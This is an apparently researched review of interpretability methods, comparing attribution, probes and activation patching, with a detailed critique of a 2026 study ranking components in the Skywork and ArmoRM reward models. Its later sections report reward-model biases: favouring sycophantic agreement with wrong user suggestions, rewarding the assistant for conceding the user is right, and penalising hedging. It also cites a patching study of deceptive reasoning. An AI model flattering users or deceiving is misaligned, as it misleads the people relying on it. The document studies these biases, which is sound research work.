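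Sometimes the two methods find different parts of the same path through the model. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and swapped the numbers to make the corrupted prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching at the last position identified two attention heads in layer 24. Direct attribution, applied to individual MLP neurons, identified one in layer 30 that favours "Yes" and another in layer 31 that favours "No". When they patched the paths from heads to neurons, they found that one of the two heads was the main input to the "Yes" neuron and the other to the "No" neuron. The head and neuron rankings can't be correlated because they share no units, but the results are consistent with each other.

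*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used attribution to narrow the search to layers 21 to 35. Patching on 71 prompt pairs then traced most of the effect to the attention parts of layers 21 and 24 and the MLPs of layers 31 and 35. The methods agreed on the region, which is a much easier test than agreeing on how to rank the components within it.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues for direct attribution over patching when looking for heads that decide what a model does when the examples in its prompt contradict each other. If one head detects the contradiction and a later head resolves it, patching a clean activation into the first head removes the contradiction, so that head appears to resolve it. The study calls such cases false positives and uses direct attribution to find the resolving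 heads. This objection to patching is fair if a researcher wants to know which head writes the decision. But the detecting head also influences the answer, and someone who wants to change the model's behaviour would need to know about it.

### Gradient estimates against exact patching

Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to robot-control models, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", using a synonym or deleting the instruction. They intervened on the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured how much the model's error against recorded movements changed.

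In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching ranked the effects almost exactly as exact patching did. In π0.5 the two rankings were nearly unrelated, partly because some predicted effects had the wrong sign. In four layers, the gradient predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding this type of alteration raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, which is still low. Both models are transformers that learned to generate movements with the same type of objective, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that attribution patching will work on another, even a similar one.

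Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how similar each layer's activations were before and after an alteration. Reversing a direction in GR00T N1.7 hardly changed this similarity, but its effect on the movements, as measured by attribution patching, was among the largest. Attribution patching is trustworthy for this model, so this is reasonable evidence that a change can be small by an observational measure and still have a large effect.

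The figure of 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B understates the agreement that most researchers care about. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150, and the Pearson correlation was 0.98, so most of the disagreement was among heads with small effects. In Skywork, by contrast, the methods disagree about which components rank highest.

### Probes and the features behind them

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. It is less closely tied to the model's output than direct attribution is, because it can use any direction that carries the information, not only the one the output layer uses. A probe may also rely on a correlated property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech, and a complex enough probe can fit noise.

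*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer identified the right answer to 74% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. No attention or MLP layer comes after that point, so the model had the information but failed to turn it into the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and took its activations at the last token of the prompt in layer 20. The probe separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. They then broke the activations down into 16,384 autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways. With $w$ as the probe's weight vector, $d_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ as its activation and $M$ as the logit of "True" minus the logit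 of "False", the rankings used

$$|w \cdot d_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|.$$

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

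The difference was smaller in repeated tests. Across five resamplings of the data, removing shared features changed 10.5% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 5.9%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using one half of the data and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

A further comparison, with 16 features in every set, changes how one should interpret the low correlation.

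| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features with the highest gradients had no more effect than removing those with the highest probe weights, so the gradient ranking isn't a reliable measure of causal importance. Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective set using a readout. They chose the 16 features that best reproduced the probe's score, taking into account how strongly each was active. Removing these features had nearly the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of answers.

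Ranking features by weight alone was a mistake, because a feature can point exactly along the probe's direction yet almost never be active. Direct attribution avoids this problem by using the component's actual output, so the correlation of 0.10 is weak evidence of how well direct attribution would do on the same model.

### Information that a model doesn't use

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can write down the intermediate steps in advance. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is

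$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, when $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 0$, the answer is 15. The transformers got 99.83% of test questions right. At the token that holds $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, as if the model were computing the formula there.

Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions received from that token by replacing the information that reached them through attention with values from another question. If the output relied on $N/B^D$, changing any of the three numbers should have changed the answer. Values from a question with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed it, but values from one with a different $D$ produced the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore used this token only to determine which digit to report. Probes also recovered the quantities fairly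 well before any training, so they may have succeeded partly because the quantities are easy to decode from such a network.

Two studies intervened directly on the directions or circuits that probes use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network feed a probe for a concept and which feed the next-token prediction. For the concept of reasoning, removing the parts that fed only the probe changed none of the predicted tokens. Removing the parts that fed only the prediction changed 92% of the predicted tokens but barely changed the probe's score. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined small recurrent networks that solve mazes, Sudoku and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Probes could decode many properties of the solution, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones. Intervening on the networks' complete states had much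 larger effects, so the networks did depend on those states.

Information can also become readable well before the layer where it affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model represents the expertise of its conversation partner. A probe decoded expertise best at layer 8, but inserting the corresponding activation difference there had no effect. Inserting the same difference began to affect the output near layer 36. A control property showed no such delay. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations. It proposes that the delay is longer when the model has to infer a property than when the prompt states it.

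In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), decodability and causal effect peaked at the same layer of Chameleon-7B. An intervention along one direction had its largest effect at layer 5, where a probe on that direction was 100% accurate. This agreement is less useful than it sounds, because the probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15. A probe on the full activation couldn't rank the layers at all, since it was perfect at all 32.

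*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked readability and causal effect during training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Probes decoded the target almost perfectly from step 1,000 on in every model. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the right answer's lead over the next-best token. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no different from that of adding a random direction. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe's direction made the right answer less likely.

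The early results are less informative than the late ones. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.52, where 0.5 is chance), so steering it towards the right answer wasn't likely to work. By the end of training that score was 0.91, and the probe's direction still had no detectable effect. Small effects could have gone undetected, because random directions typically changed the lead by about 0.03 in the two largest models, roughly twice the largest effect in the study. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found the same order of events but weaker results.

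### Intervening through lenses, probes and autoencoders

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared readouts by using each one to edit a model. They tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the lenses, they raised the score of a topic word such as "coffee" and converted the scores back into an activation with a pseudoinverse. For an autoencoder, they raised the feature labelled with that topic, and for a probe, they added its weight vector to the activation. They then checked whether the model mentioned the topic in its next 30 tokens, using ten topics and 210 open-ended prompts.

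The two lenses generally succeeded most often for an edit of a given size. They inserted the topic in about half to 60% of cases while keeping the text about as coherent as usual. The probes needed larger edits, although they had all classified their test sentences perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental differences between the training sentences, and that many autoencoder features had inaccurate labels. Asking the model to discuss the topic combined success and coherence better than any of these edits.

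The test favours the lenses, because success meant producing a particular word and lenses are built from the directions that produce words. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make a model write in French, since no small set of tokens stands for a whole language. They also found that autoencoder edits and lens edits for the same concept were nearly at right angles even when both worked, so two methods can pass a causal test with almost unrelated directions.

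### Depth, type of unit and task

Agreement is most clearly related to depth. In the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, direct attribution and ablation agreed mainly in late layers, and the tuned lens passed its causal test at layer 18 of a 24-layer model. The gradient estimates for π0.5 were worst in early layers. But the Gemma heads with zero direct attribution show that being in a late layer doesn't guarantee agreement. Researchers should therefore check for indirect effects instead of relying on the layer number.

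The evidence doesn't support a similar rule for types of unit. No study here compares heads, MLPs and autoencoder features using the same two methods on the same task, so differences between studies could come from the models or the replacement values as easily as from the type of unit.

The task seems to matter when it determines whether a component writes the answer itself. Direct attribution worked well for heads that promote the next item in a list or suppress a digit already in the grid, but poorly for heads whose output later MLPs converted into a sign. The successes may be less typical than they look, because Gould and colleagues picked L12H0 for its high score on a readout. Several of the probe studies are biased the other way, toward disagreement, because researchers designed them to separate what a model represents from what it uses.

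## The comparison on two open reward models

Nadaf's April 2026 comparison appears to be the only one that ranks a reward model's components by both a readout and an intervention. On two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, the average correlations between the two rankings were zero or slightly negative. Nadaf concludes that direct attribution doesn't predict causal importance in either model. That is a sound warning for auditors, but the experiment is small, and several features of its design would lower the correlations regardless of how the models work.

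### Two related models

Both models have 32 layers and therefore 64 components. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has an ordinary reward head, with one row of weights and one score. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the original version with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 80,000 preference pairs, and none of the several other losses they tried worked better. According to Skywork's model card, the model started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and version 0.2 left out 4,957 training pairs whose text overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The removal matters here because Nadaf's preference pairs come from RewardBench.

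ArmoRM-Llama3-8B has 19 rows instead of one. Each row predicts a rating for one objective, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, code style or verbosity. A small network called a gate then decides how much each rating counts. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, explain, the gate reads the vector at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Safety can then count for more when a request is dangerous and for less when it concerns mathematics. Most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. Leaving out constants, the score is

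$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(W_k - \lambda_k W_{\text{verb}}\big)\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the normalised vector at the last token, $W_k$ is the row for objective $k$, $g_k(x)$ is the gate's weight for prompt $x$, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the verbosity correction.

Only these output layers were new. Wang and colleagues took the 32 layers below them from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an earlier reward model with a single score, and froze those weights while training the rest. Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable crystallisation depth to its many objectives. The frozen weights undercut this interpretation, because training on those objectives changed only the direction along which the lens measures the 64 components, not the components themselves.

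The two models are also related through their training data. For 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%) in Skywork's original training set, ArmoRM scored five responses, and the highest-scoring one was labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. Skywork therefore learned largely from ArmoRM's scores, so a result that appears in both models is weaker evidence about reward models in general than one that appears in two unrelated models.

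### The experiment and its results

Nadaf computed direct attributions on up to 200 pairs per category, but patched components on only the first pair in each of three categories. Each noising patch ran from the first token up to the length of the shorter text. Nadaf then compared the absolute changes in score with the absolute attributions at the last token.

| Category | Skywork correlation | ArmoRM correlation | Skywork p-value | ArmoRM p-value |
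|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 | 0.042 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 | 0.598 | 0.556 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 | | |

Nadaf miscounts these results, reporting three negative correlations and two significant ones when four are negative and three have p-values below 0.05. The library's page describes the correlations as "never positive", which is true of the two averages but not of ArmoRM's results on correctness and safety. The correct counts support Nadaf's conclusion slightly more than the published ones.

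On Skywork, the top of each ranking shows the contrast more clearly than the correlations. The numbers in brackets are in points of reward.

| Rank | Attribution, helpfulness | Patching, helpfulness | Patching, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP, layer 31 (5.60) | MLP, layer 0 (30.31) | Attention, layer 11 (15.75) |
| 2 | MLP, layer 30 (1.90) | MLP, layer 1 (11.53) | Attention, layer 9 (13.94) |
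| 3 | MLP, layer 29 (0.91) | Attention, layer 0 (6.09) | Attention, layer 14 (13.03) |

The attribution ranking is stable across these categories. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors on at least 198 of 200 Skywork pairs in each category, and on at least 192 of 200 ArmoRM pairs. Below the last MLP, ArmoRM's ranking varied more. On safety pairs, for example, the second most frequent contributor was the MLP in layer 12, which reached the top ten on 139 of 200. Any two categories shared at least nine of their ten most frequent contributors on Skywork, and between six and eight on ArmoRM.

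The patching ranking differed greatly between the two Skywork pairs in the table. With only one pair per category, nobody can tell whether Skywork processes helpfulness and correctness differently or whether any two pairs would have differed as much.

The result also depends on the choice of coefficient. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, Pearson's coefficient was +0.42 with a p-value of 0.0005, while Spearman's was only +0.125. Nadaf attributes the difference to Pearson's sensitivity to single extreme components. But auditors most want to find extreme components, so the higher figure may be more relevant for auditing.

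### How much six correlations can show

The p-values assume that the 64 components are independent observations. They aren't, because neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream, and both attribution and patching effects tend to change gradually with depth. When two series drift in this way, a common approximation for the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab},$$

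where $a$ and $b$ are the correlations between neighbours within each series. If both were 0.7, the 64 components would be worth about 22 independent ones. The p-value for Skywork's helpfulness pair would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.04, and those for Skywork's correctness pair and ArmoRM's helpfulness pair would rise to 0.25 and 0.20. The value of 0.7 is only an illustration, but researchers could calculate the real one from Nadaf's data. Even without this correction, only Skywork's helpfulness pair passes the stricter threshold of 0.008 that is usual for six tests at once.

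For a claim about reward models in general, the sample size is the number of preference pairs, not the number of components. If the three Skywork pairs are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average correlation is −0.73 to +0.21. For ArmoRM, the interval is −0.58 to +0.52. Strong agreement is therefore unlikely on Skywork under this procedure, while ArmoRM's results are compatible with moderate agreement.

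Nadaf acknowledges that each correlation describes a single pair, but considers the overall conclusion robust because it held across six combinations of model and category. This repetition makes a chance result less likely, but a flaw in the procedure would affect all six.

Rounding is another source of error. Nadaf ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, it can represent only multiples of 1/16. The two example scores on Skywork's model card, 13.6875 and −9.1875, are both such multiples. If the head outputs a score of this size, a component that shifts the score by 0.02 may appear to shift it by 0 or by 0.0625. This hardly matters for an effect of 30 points, but it could substantially change the ranking of the many components with tiny effects.

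### Misaligned tokens and a 30-point effect

The most serious problem is how Nadaf patched responses of different lengths. If the preferred response is longer, the patch misses its last token, so patching either component in layer 31 has exactly zero effect. In that case, patching the MLP in layer 30 can affect the score only through the attention in layer 31. This procedure could therefore produce the near-zero effects of the late MLPs even if the model depended on them heavily.

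A few such components can lower the whole correlation noticeably. Suppose that the three MLPs at the top of the attribution ranking come last in the patching ranking, and that the other 61 components are in random order. Spearman's coefficient can be written as

$$\rho = \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)} \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(q_i - \bar q),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are a component's two ranks. The three MLPs contribute −0.128 to this sum after scaling, and the others contribute −0.006 on average. The expected correlation is −0.13, about half of Skywork's average, with no relation at all among the remaining components.

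At the other end of the network, patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31 points, probably because it disrupted the model rather than removing a preference. Removing a preference could have an effect that large only if the patched pair had a gap far above the average of 6.4. Large gaps do occur, and the model card's two scores, for a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, are 22.9 points apart. But the attributions suggest that the patched pair had a much smaller gap. The top three add up to 8.41, and no other component contributed more than 0.91. For the gap to reach 30 points, the remaining 61 components would have to add 0.36 each on average, with hardly any of them cancelling out.

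This reasoning assumes that attributions and patch effects are both in the units of the model's score. Nadaf's formula for the patch effect projects the change in the final residual stream onto $w_r$ without normalisation, but the library applies normalisation when it computes actual scores. If the code follows the formula, 30.31 isn't a change in the score and can't be compared with the gap.

Comparing ArmoRM with Skywork weakly tests whether the patches disrupted the models' computation. Nadaf puts ArmoRM's patching effects at about 300 times smaller than Skywork's, but its average helpfulness gap was only 80 times smaller. The patches therefore disturbed ArmoRM less relative to its helpfulness gap, and its correlations were also less negative. Two models with different output layers can't establish a pattern, but this difference is in the direction we would expect if disruption lowered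 the correlations.

### ArmoRM's averaged direction

Direct attribution requires a single direction, and ArmoRM's changes with the prompt. Nadaf argues that any fixed direction would misrepresent the gate, and uses the plain average of the 19 rows as an approximation:

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} W_k.$$

The approximation was unnecessary for this experiment. The gate reads only the prompt, and both responses in a preference pair have the same prompt. Each pair therefore has one exact direction,

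$$w(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(W_k - \lambda_k W_{\text{verb}}\big).$$

Noising doesn't disturb it, because activations at the prompt's positions are identical in the two runs.

The average can differ from the exact direction in sign as well as size. The average gives every objective a weight of 1/19, or 0.053. Wang, Xiong and colleagues' model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, lists the three largest weights for a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. On that prompt, a component that raised the verbosity rating by one point and changed no other rating would lower the real score by 0.109, but under the averaged direction it would appear to raise the score by 0.053.

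If Nadaf measured the patches by ArmoRM's real score, he or she compared attributions for one quantity with the effects of patching on another, so a low correlation is unsurprising. If Nadaf measured both attributions and patches along the average, they concern the same score, but ArmoRM never outputs that score. Either way, ArmoRM's average of −0.027 is weaker evidence than Skywork's −0.256.

### Redundancy and the single score

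Nadaf attributes the disagreement to the structure of the models, in which parallel paths make up for a missing late MLP but no later component can recover what the early layers supply.

Compensation of this kind occurs in language models, but it can't explain the sharpest disagreement, at the last MLP. The truncated patch explains that case better. For the first MLP, misaligned tokens and ordinary downstream dependence would both produce a large effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Redundancy remains plausible for the late MLPs before the last one, though Nadaf didn't measure how later components responded to any patch.

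Nadaf also suggests that the gap between the methods is sharper in reward models than in language models, because the output is a scalar and later components can compensate by restoring one number instead of a whole distribution over tokens. But most patching studies of language models also measure one number, the difference between two logits, which depends on a single direction just as a reward does. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't specifically favour compensation either, since it never removes a component.

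The comparison with language models also has no matched control, because Nadaf didn't run the same procedure on a language model. Published results vary too much to serve as a baseline. *Characterize Then Distill* found no correlation between direct attribution and exact patching. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched individual attention heads in three language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between a head's patching effect and how much its activation differed between the two prompts. That readout ignores whether the difference points towards the answer, so it isn't direct attribution, but the result shows that a simple observational measure can agree moderately with exact patching.

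### A fairer test

A better experiment would start with pairs whose tokens correspond. The apples problem on Skywork's model card is close to ideal. Both answers follow the same steps until one divides nine apples among three people and the other among two. With a few more edits, they could have the same number of tokens and differ only in a few digits and words. The large gap between the two answers' scores would also make small effects easier to see.

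Even when two texts have the same number of tokens, the tokens at a given position may not correspond. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, patched a whole sentence of a deceptive text with activations from an honest one. Where the honest text was too short, it added honest sentences until there were enough tokens, then matched the two token by token. This avoids truncation but not misalignment, whereas pairs that differ by small edits avoid both.

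Natural pairs are still usable if the researcher patches only the last token. A chat-formatted response normally ends with the same closing marker whatever its length, so the two final positions correspond. Last-token patches can have large effects in this type of network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) replaced the last-token outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Skywork was trained from, on examples where Llama had answered sycophantically. Replacing the outputs of four heads cut the rate of sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%, and adding more heads changed little.

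To find where the two rankings diverge, the researcher would then widen the intervention in stages. At each stage, they would compute the rank correlation with direct attribution, using the exact direction and each response's own normalisation scale.

| Tokens patched | What can respond | What a new drop in agreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Nothing (scale and later components held fixed) | An error in the readout or the code |
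| Last token | The normalisation scale | Rescaling |
| Last token | The scale and later components | Compensation, erasure and other indirect effects |
| All tokens, in aligned pairs | Everything | Processing at earlier positions |
| All tokens, in natural pairs | Everything | Misaligned tokens |

The first stage measures the direct effect by intervention, so it checks the whole procedure before anyone interprets a disagreement. If Nadaf's explanation is right, most of the drop should come at the third stage. If most of it came at the last stage instead, the published result would be largely an artefact of misalignment.

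At the reported speed of half an hour per pair, 100 pairs would take only about two days on one A100. Last-token patches need far less compute because no earlier position can attend to the last token, so a researcher can store the computation for the earlier positions once and rerun only the final token for each patch. *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, patched ten layers on 400 questions in each of ten conditions and resampled the questions 1,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. Resampling preference pairs in the same way would avoid the assumption that components are independent. Nadaf's six correlations have a standard deviation of 0.22, and if that is typical, 100 pairs would estimate the average to within about 0.04.

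With several pairs, a researcher could also check how well the component ranking from patching on one pair predicts the ranking from patching on another. If these rankings agree only weakly, no single ranking, from a readout or an intervention, will predict the effects on a new pair well.

Comparing components within bands of similar depth would show whether the readout can rank components at similar depths, even if it fails across the whole model. Suppose three early components have attributions of 1, 2 and 3 and patching effects of 30, 40 and 50, while three late ones have attributions of 4, 5 and 6 and patching effects of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation over all six is −0.54, yet the two methods give the same order within each group. An auditor could then rely on the readout to choose between late components, but not to compare an early component with a late one. For models like Skywork, four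 bands of eight layers would contain 16 components each.

Testing whether reward models are special would require controls:

- **The original language model.** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same 64 components as Skywork before reward training. A researcher could add the same yes-or-no question about quality after each response and use the logit difference between the two answers as the output.
- **The single-score version of ArmoRM.** FsfairX has the same 32 layers as ArmoRM and a different head, so any difference between their correlations must come from the output layers. Nadaf's library already supports it.
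- **Random directions.** Every patched run produces a complete final vector, which a researcher can project onto any direction at almost no cost. If attribution and patching disagree just as much along random directions, the disagreement comes from the network's general structure and isn't specific to reward.

### Replications and the proposed scale study

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the component ranking or published a revision that patches more pairs. The library has reached version 1.0.0, and its page still gives the original averages.

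Nadaf proposes studying how the disagreement changes with model size, and expects it to widen in larger models as the number of redundant pathways grows. The plan names Skywork reward models built on Gemma 2 with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, followed by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. But the series that Liu and colleagues describe includes only one Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, and its 8-billion-parameter model is based on Llama. Comparing those two would change the architecture along with the size. Nemotron also differs in that its head outputs five ratings. To isolate size, the study would need several reward models from one family, trained on the same preference pairs. It would also need patches that don't depend on response length, or the length problem would affect every model.

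## Other evidence about what reward models reward

Component rankings show which parts of a reward model affect its score, but not which qualities of a response raise that score. To find those qualities, researchers edit the text of responses, examine or change features and directions inside the model, or adjust the weights of the reward head. Observations and interventions can disagree at each of these levels too.

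### Rewriting the response

The simplest test for length bias compares the average scores of long and short responses. This is a readout because it uses the responses as they are. It can mislead if the long responses in a dataset are also more accurate, because a reward model that ignores length will still score them higher.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, intervene on the text instead. They want to know how much the score would change if one attribute of a response changed and everything else stayed the same:

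$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big].$$

Here $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the attribute, and ATE stands for average treatment effect. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so they asked GPT-4o to write the other and change nothing else. GPT-4o still made other changes, such as correcting typos, which it nearly always did whatever attribute it was supposed to change.

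Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let $y'$ be the first rewrite, which flips the attribute, and $y''$ a rewrite of $y'$ that flips it back. RATE never uses the score of the original:

$$\text{estimate} = \begin{cases} r(x,y'') - r(x,y') & \text{if the original had the attribute,} \\ r(x,y') - r(x,y'') & \text{if it didn't.} \end{cases}$$

RATE compares two texts that GPT-4o has rewritten, so both have its corrections. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and scored them with FsfairX. One review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review is 0. Across the dataset, the estimates from raw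 averages and single rewrites became more negative as the share of typos grew, while RATE's stayed near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model, since length shouldn't affect its output much. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 reviews, with long reviews more likely to be positive in each successive sample. The raw averages followed this correlation closely. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

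The errors cancel exactly if GPT-4o's unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Rewriting for length could easily violate the first condition. Suppose GPT-4o lengthens answers by adding an example worth 2 points and shortens them by deleting it. RATE would then estimate the effect of length at 2 points even if the reward model rewards only the example. Its estimate is best understood as the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when told to make a text longer.

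On the reward models tested, which included FsfairX and ArmoRM, raw averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length biases may be mostly artefacts of such averages. They print eight randomly chosen answers with ArmoRM's scores. When the originals are compared with single rewrites, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average. With RATE's comparison, the difference is 0.002.

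### Persistent biases and a correction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues studied five reward models by editing the text and intervening on a direction. Three belong to Skywork's V2 series, which succeeded the model Nadaf examined. The other two are a Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model based on DeBERTa.

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues paired correct solutions to school mathematics problems with incorrect ones of similar length. They had a language model expand the correct solutions from about 170 words to 480. A reward model that scored only correctness would score the short and long versions above the incorrect solution equally often. The last column gives the result for the long version after they removed a "length direction" from the reward model.

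| Reward model | Correct solution chosen, short | Correct solution chosen, long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model favours long solutions, while the newer ones penalise them. Yet among the natural responses in RewardBench 2, a standard test set, longer ones scored higher on both Llama models, with rank correlations of 0.27 for Skywork and 0.37 for the Allen Institute's model. An auditor relying on these correlations would conclude that the two models reward length, even though lengthening a correct solution makes them less likely to choose it. The different texts may explain part of this contrast, but one would also expect it if longer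 responses tend to be better for other reasons.

ArmoRM's correction for verbosity depends on a correlation of the same kind. Wang and colleagues set the penalty on each rating so that the adjusted rating had zero rank correlation with the verbosity rating on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. If longer answers in that collection were better, this correction would make ArmoRM undervalue them.

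The experiment by Fein and colleagues has a weakness that RATE was designed to avoid. They compared an original solution with a single rewrite, so any mistakes or awkward phrasing the rewriter added would count as an effect of length. They could check for this by having the rewriter shorten the long solutions again and scoring the results.

Their correction uses the final vector at the last token, just before the reward head. They average this vector over long solutions, subtract the average over short ones, and scale the difference to length 1. With $p$ as this direction, they replace each vector $h$ with

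$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1. If the reward head is linear, the score changes by exactly $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w_r \cdot p)$, which is the negative of the direction's own direct attribution when $\alpha$ is 1. Readout and intervention can't disagree this late in the network, because no attention or MLP part remains to respond. For the same reason, a successful correction doesn't reveal which earlier components measured length.

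The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Placing an admission of doubt before a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After Fein and colleagues removed the corresponding direction, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The corrected models still preferred direct answers in some cases. When Skywork V2 Llama could rank the unhedged answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 59% to 74% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 23% to 51% when it couldn't.

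To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers each model ranked correctly, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A weaker bias towards the writing styles of particular language models also seemed too complex to correct by removing a single direction.

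Together, the corrections for length, position and hedging reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 512 new prompts. In this test, the length correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. This test is closer to practical use than the mathematics pairs because the reward models had to choose among ordinary responses.

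### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

The methods described so far require a researcher to suspect a bias in advance. A sparse autoencoder's features can suggest biases that nobody thought to test for.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early example. It examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using autoencoders at six layers with about 32,000 features each. It narrowed each layer's features to 300 candidates with attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, then ablated these one at a time to measure their actual effects on the score.

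Some of the features looked like poor guides to quality. The model penalised web addresses and rewarded the assistant for saying that it was wrong and the user was right. Adding such phrases to a response raised its score, so intervening on the text confirmed the bias. But ablating the matching features removed only part of the gain. The text edits must also have changed something those features didn't capture, such as punctuation or a related feature.

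The training data probably explains why the model gave lower scores to responses containing web addresses. A reader commenting on the work counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained one, and 199 in which only the preferred response did. However, the model was weak and the search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, so these particular biases may not occur in newer models.

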